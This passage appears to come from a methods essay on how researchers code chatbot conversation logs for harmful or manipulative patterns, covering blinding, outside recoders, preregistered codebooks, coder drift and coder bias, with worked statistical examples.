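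Coders may also guess what the researchers hid from them. Chatbots have recognisable styles, newspapers have quoted some of the logs from fatal cases, and the redesigned chatbots in the study by Foote and colleagues could be identified by their opening question. To test for this, researchers can ask coders to guess which of two chatbots wrote each of 100 replies. Coders who can't tell should be right about 50 times. If they are right more than about 60 times, the hiding has probably failed.

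If every log in a study comes from someone who was harmed, coders know the outcome before they start reading. Researchers can hide the outcome by taking half the logs from people who were not harmed and removing the final messages that mention a crisis, so that coders have to judge the conversation itself. Researchers can also use these comparison logs to measure how often coders mark harmful patterns in conversations that ended well.

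The hypothesis is the hardest thing to hide from coders, because they can easily guess it from a codebook with 12 codes for manipulation. Adding codes for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to see friends, would make the purpose less obvious and also produce useful data. There seems to be no test of whether adding such codes changes how coders use the others.

### Outside coders and rules fixed in advance

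A direct way to check a coder who has a stake in the results is to have someone without a stake recode a sample. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contains a small example with language models in both roles. One model graded its own answers, and a model from another family regraded 60 of them without seeing the first grades. The two models agreed on 85% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.76, and their disagreements did not lean in one direction.

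The direction of the disagreements is the most useful part of that result, because a self-interested grader would probably disagree mostly in its own favour, and an agreement score alone would not reveal this. But 85% agreement on 60 messages leaves only nine disagreements. If a grader were twice as likely to err in one direction as in the other, nine disagreements would still split 5 to 4, in either direction, about 30% of the time. A team that wants to rule out a modest bias needs hundreds of recoded messages.

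Outside coders could also help with the dispute over missed referrals. Clinicians chosen by neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media could read a shuffled set of the institute's test conversations from before and after the launch. They would first decide, without seeing ChatGPT's replies, which of the teenagers' messages called for a referral, and then check whether the replies contained one. However, even two psychiatrists with no stake in a product may disagree because their clinical outlooks differ.

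Freezing and preregistering a codebook, which means publishing it with the analysis plan before coding starts, stops researchers from adjusting definitions once they can see which ones favour their argument. Baumann and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this matters, as they showed that choosing among models and prompts was enough to produce false findings. Wang and Sang provide more direct evidence. Their first rule for choosing what to reread guaranteed the classifier a better score, but under the rule they fixed in advance, it could also do worse.

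Preregistration can't remove a bias already in the codebook. If a company defines dependence so narrowly that almost nobody qualifies, fixing the definition in advance only makes the low figure reproducible. But preregistration does let critics object to the definition before the results are known, when neither side can tell which definition will favour it.

### Drift and strictness

Coders' standards can change as they work. Someone who has read 2,000 messages about secret missions may stop noticing the milder ones. If the team codes one chatbot's logs in March and another's in May, this drift will look like a difference between the chatbots. Shuffling the two sets of logs together takes little effort and prevents that mistake, because any drift then affects both chatbots about equally.

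Researchers can detect drift by hiding messages from the first week of coding among those of the last and comparing each coder's two sets of answers. No experiment appears to have shown that hidden repeats improve the final codes, although they would almost certainly reveal a large change. The closest common practice is to insert messages with known answers. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, such messages made up 2% of the material. The team paused and retrained coders whose agreement fell too low, and recoded the affected batches where necessary.

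The study had no group of coders without these checks, so it can't show what effect the checks had. At a rate of 2%, a person coding 500 comments would see only ten. If the coder's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the expected number of mistakes on those ten would rise from one to two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Unlike repeats, checks against known answers pull coders back towards the answers the team considers correct, including any bias in those answers. A coder who fails a check because of a considered minority view will learn to hide that view.

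Statistical models can correct for coders who are consistently strict or lenient, but only if the researchers assigned the logs to coders at random or had the coders read some of the same messages. Suppose Anna marks 30% of messages as harmful and Ben marks 10%. If each read a random half of the same logs, the difference must come mostly from the coders, and a model that estimates a separate baseline for each coder will adjust for it. If Anna read only chatbot X and Ben only chatbot Y, no model can separate a difference in strictness from a difference between the chatbots.

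The analysis by Maurer and colleagues is good evidence that such baselines matter, because including them can change which conclusions hold. But a baseline assumes that a strict coder is strict about everything. Sap and colleagues found that people with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to consider prejudiced posts toxic and more likely to consider posts in African American English toxic. Their overall average could look normal because the two tilts offset each other. Maurer and colleagues likewise found that hateful words affected older coders' ratings more than younger coders' ratings. To correct for tilts like these, researchers have to know which attitude to measure and which messages it affects, and no statistical correction of this kind helps if every coder leans the same way.

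Researchers can reduce the chance that coders share a bias by recruiting people who disagree. In their second study, Sap and colleagues had two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rate each post. A team coding companion-app logs could pair someone who campaigns against these apps with someone who uses one happily. No experiment seems to have tested whether opposed pairs produce more accurate codes than other pairs.

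Their separate answers would still be useful. Suppose both people mark 20 of 200 messages as manipulative, the campaigner alone marks 30 more, and the user alone marks two. The share is then 10% if a message needs both marks and 26% if it needs only one. If one chatbot looks worse than another under both rules, the campaigner and the user can agree on the ranking while disagreeing about most of the messages that at least one of them marked. If the ranking changes between the rules, it depends on whose definition of manipulation the researchers adopt.
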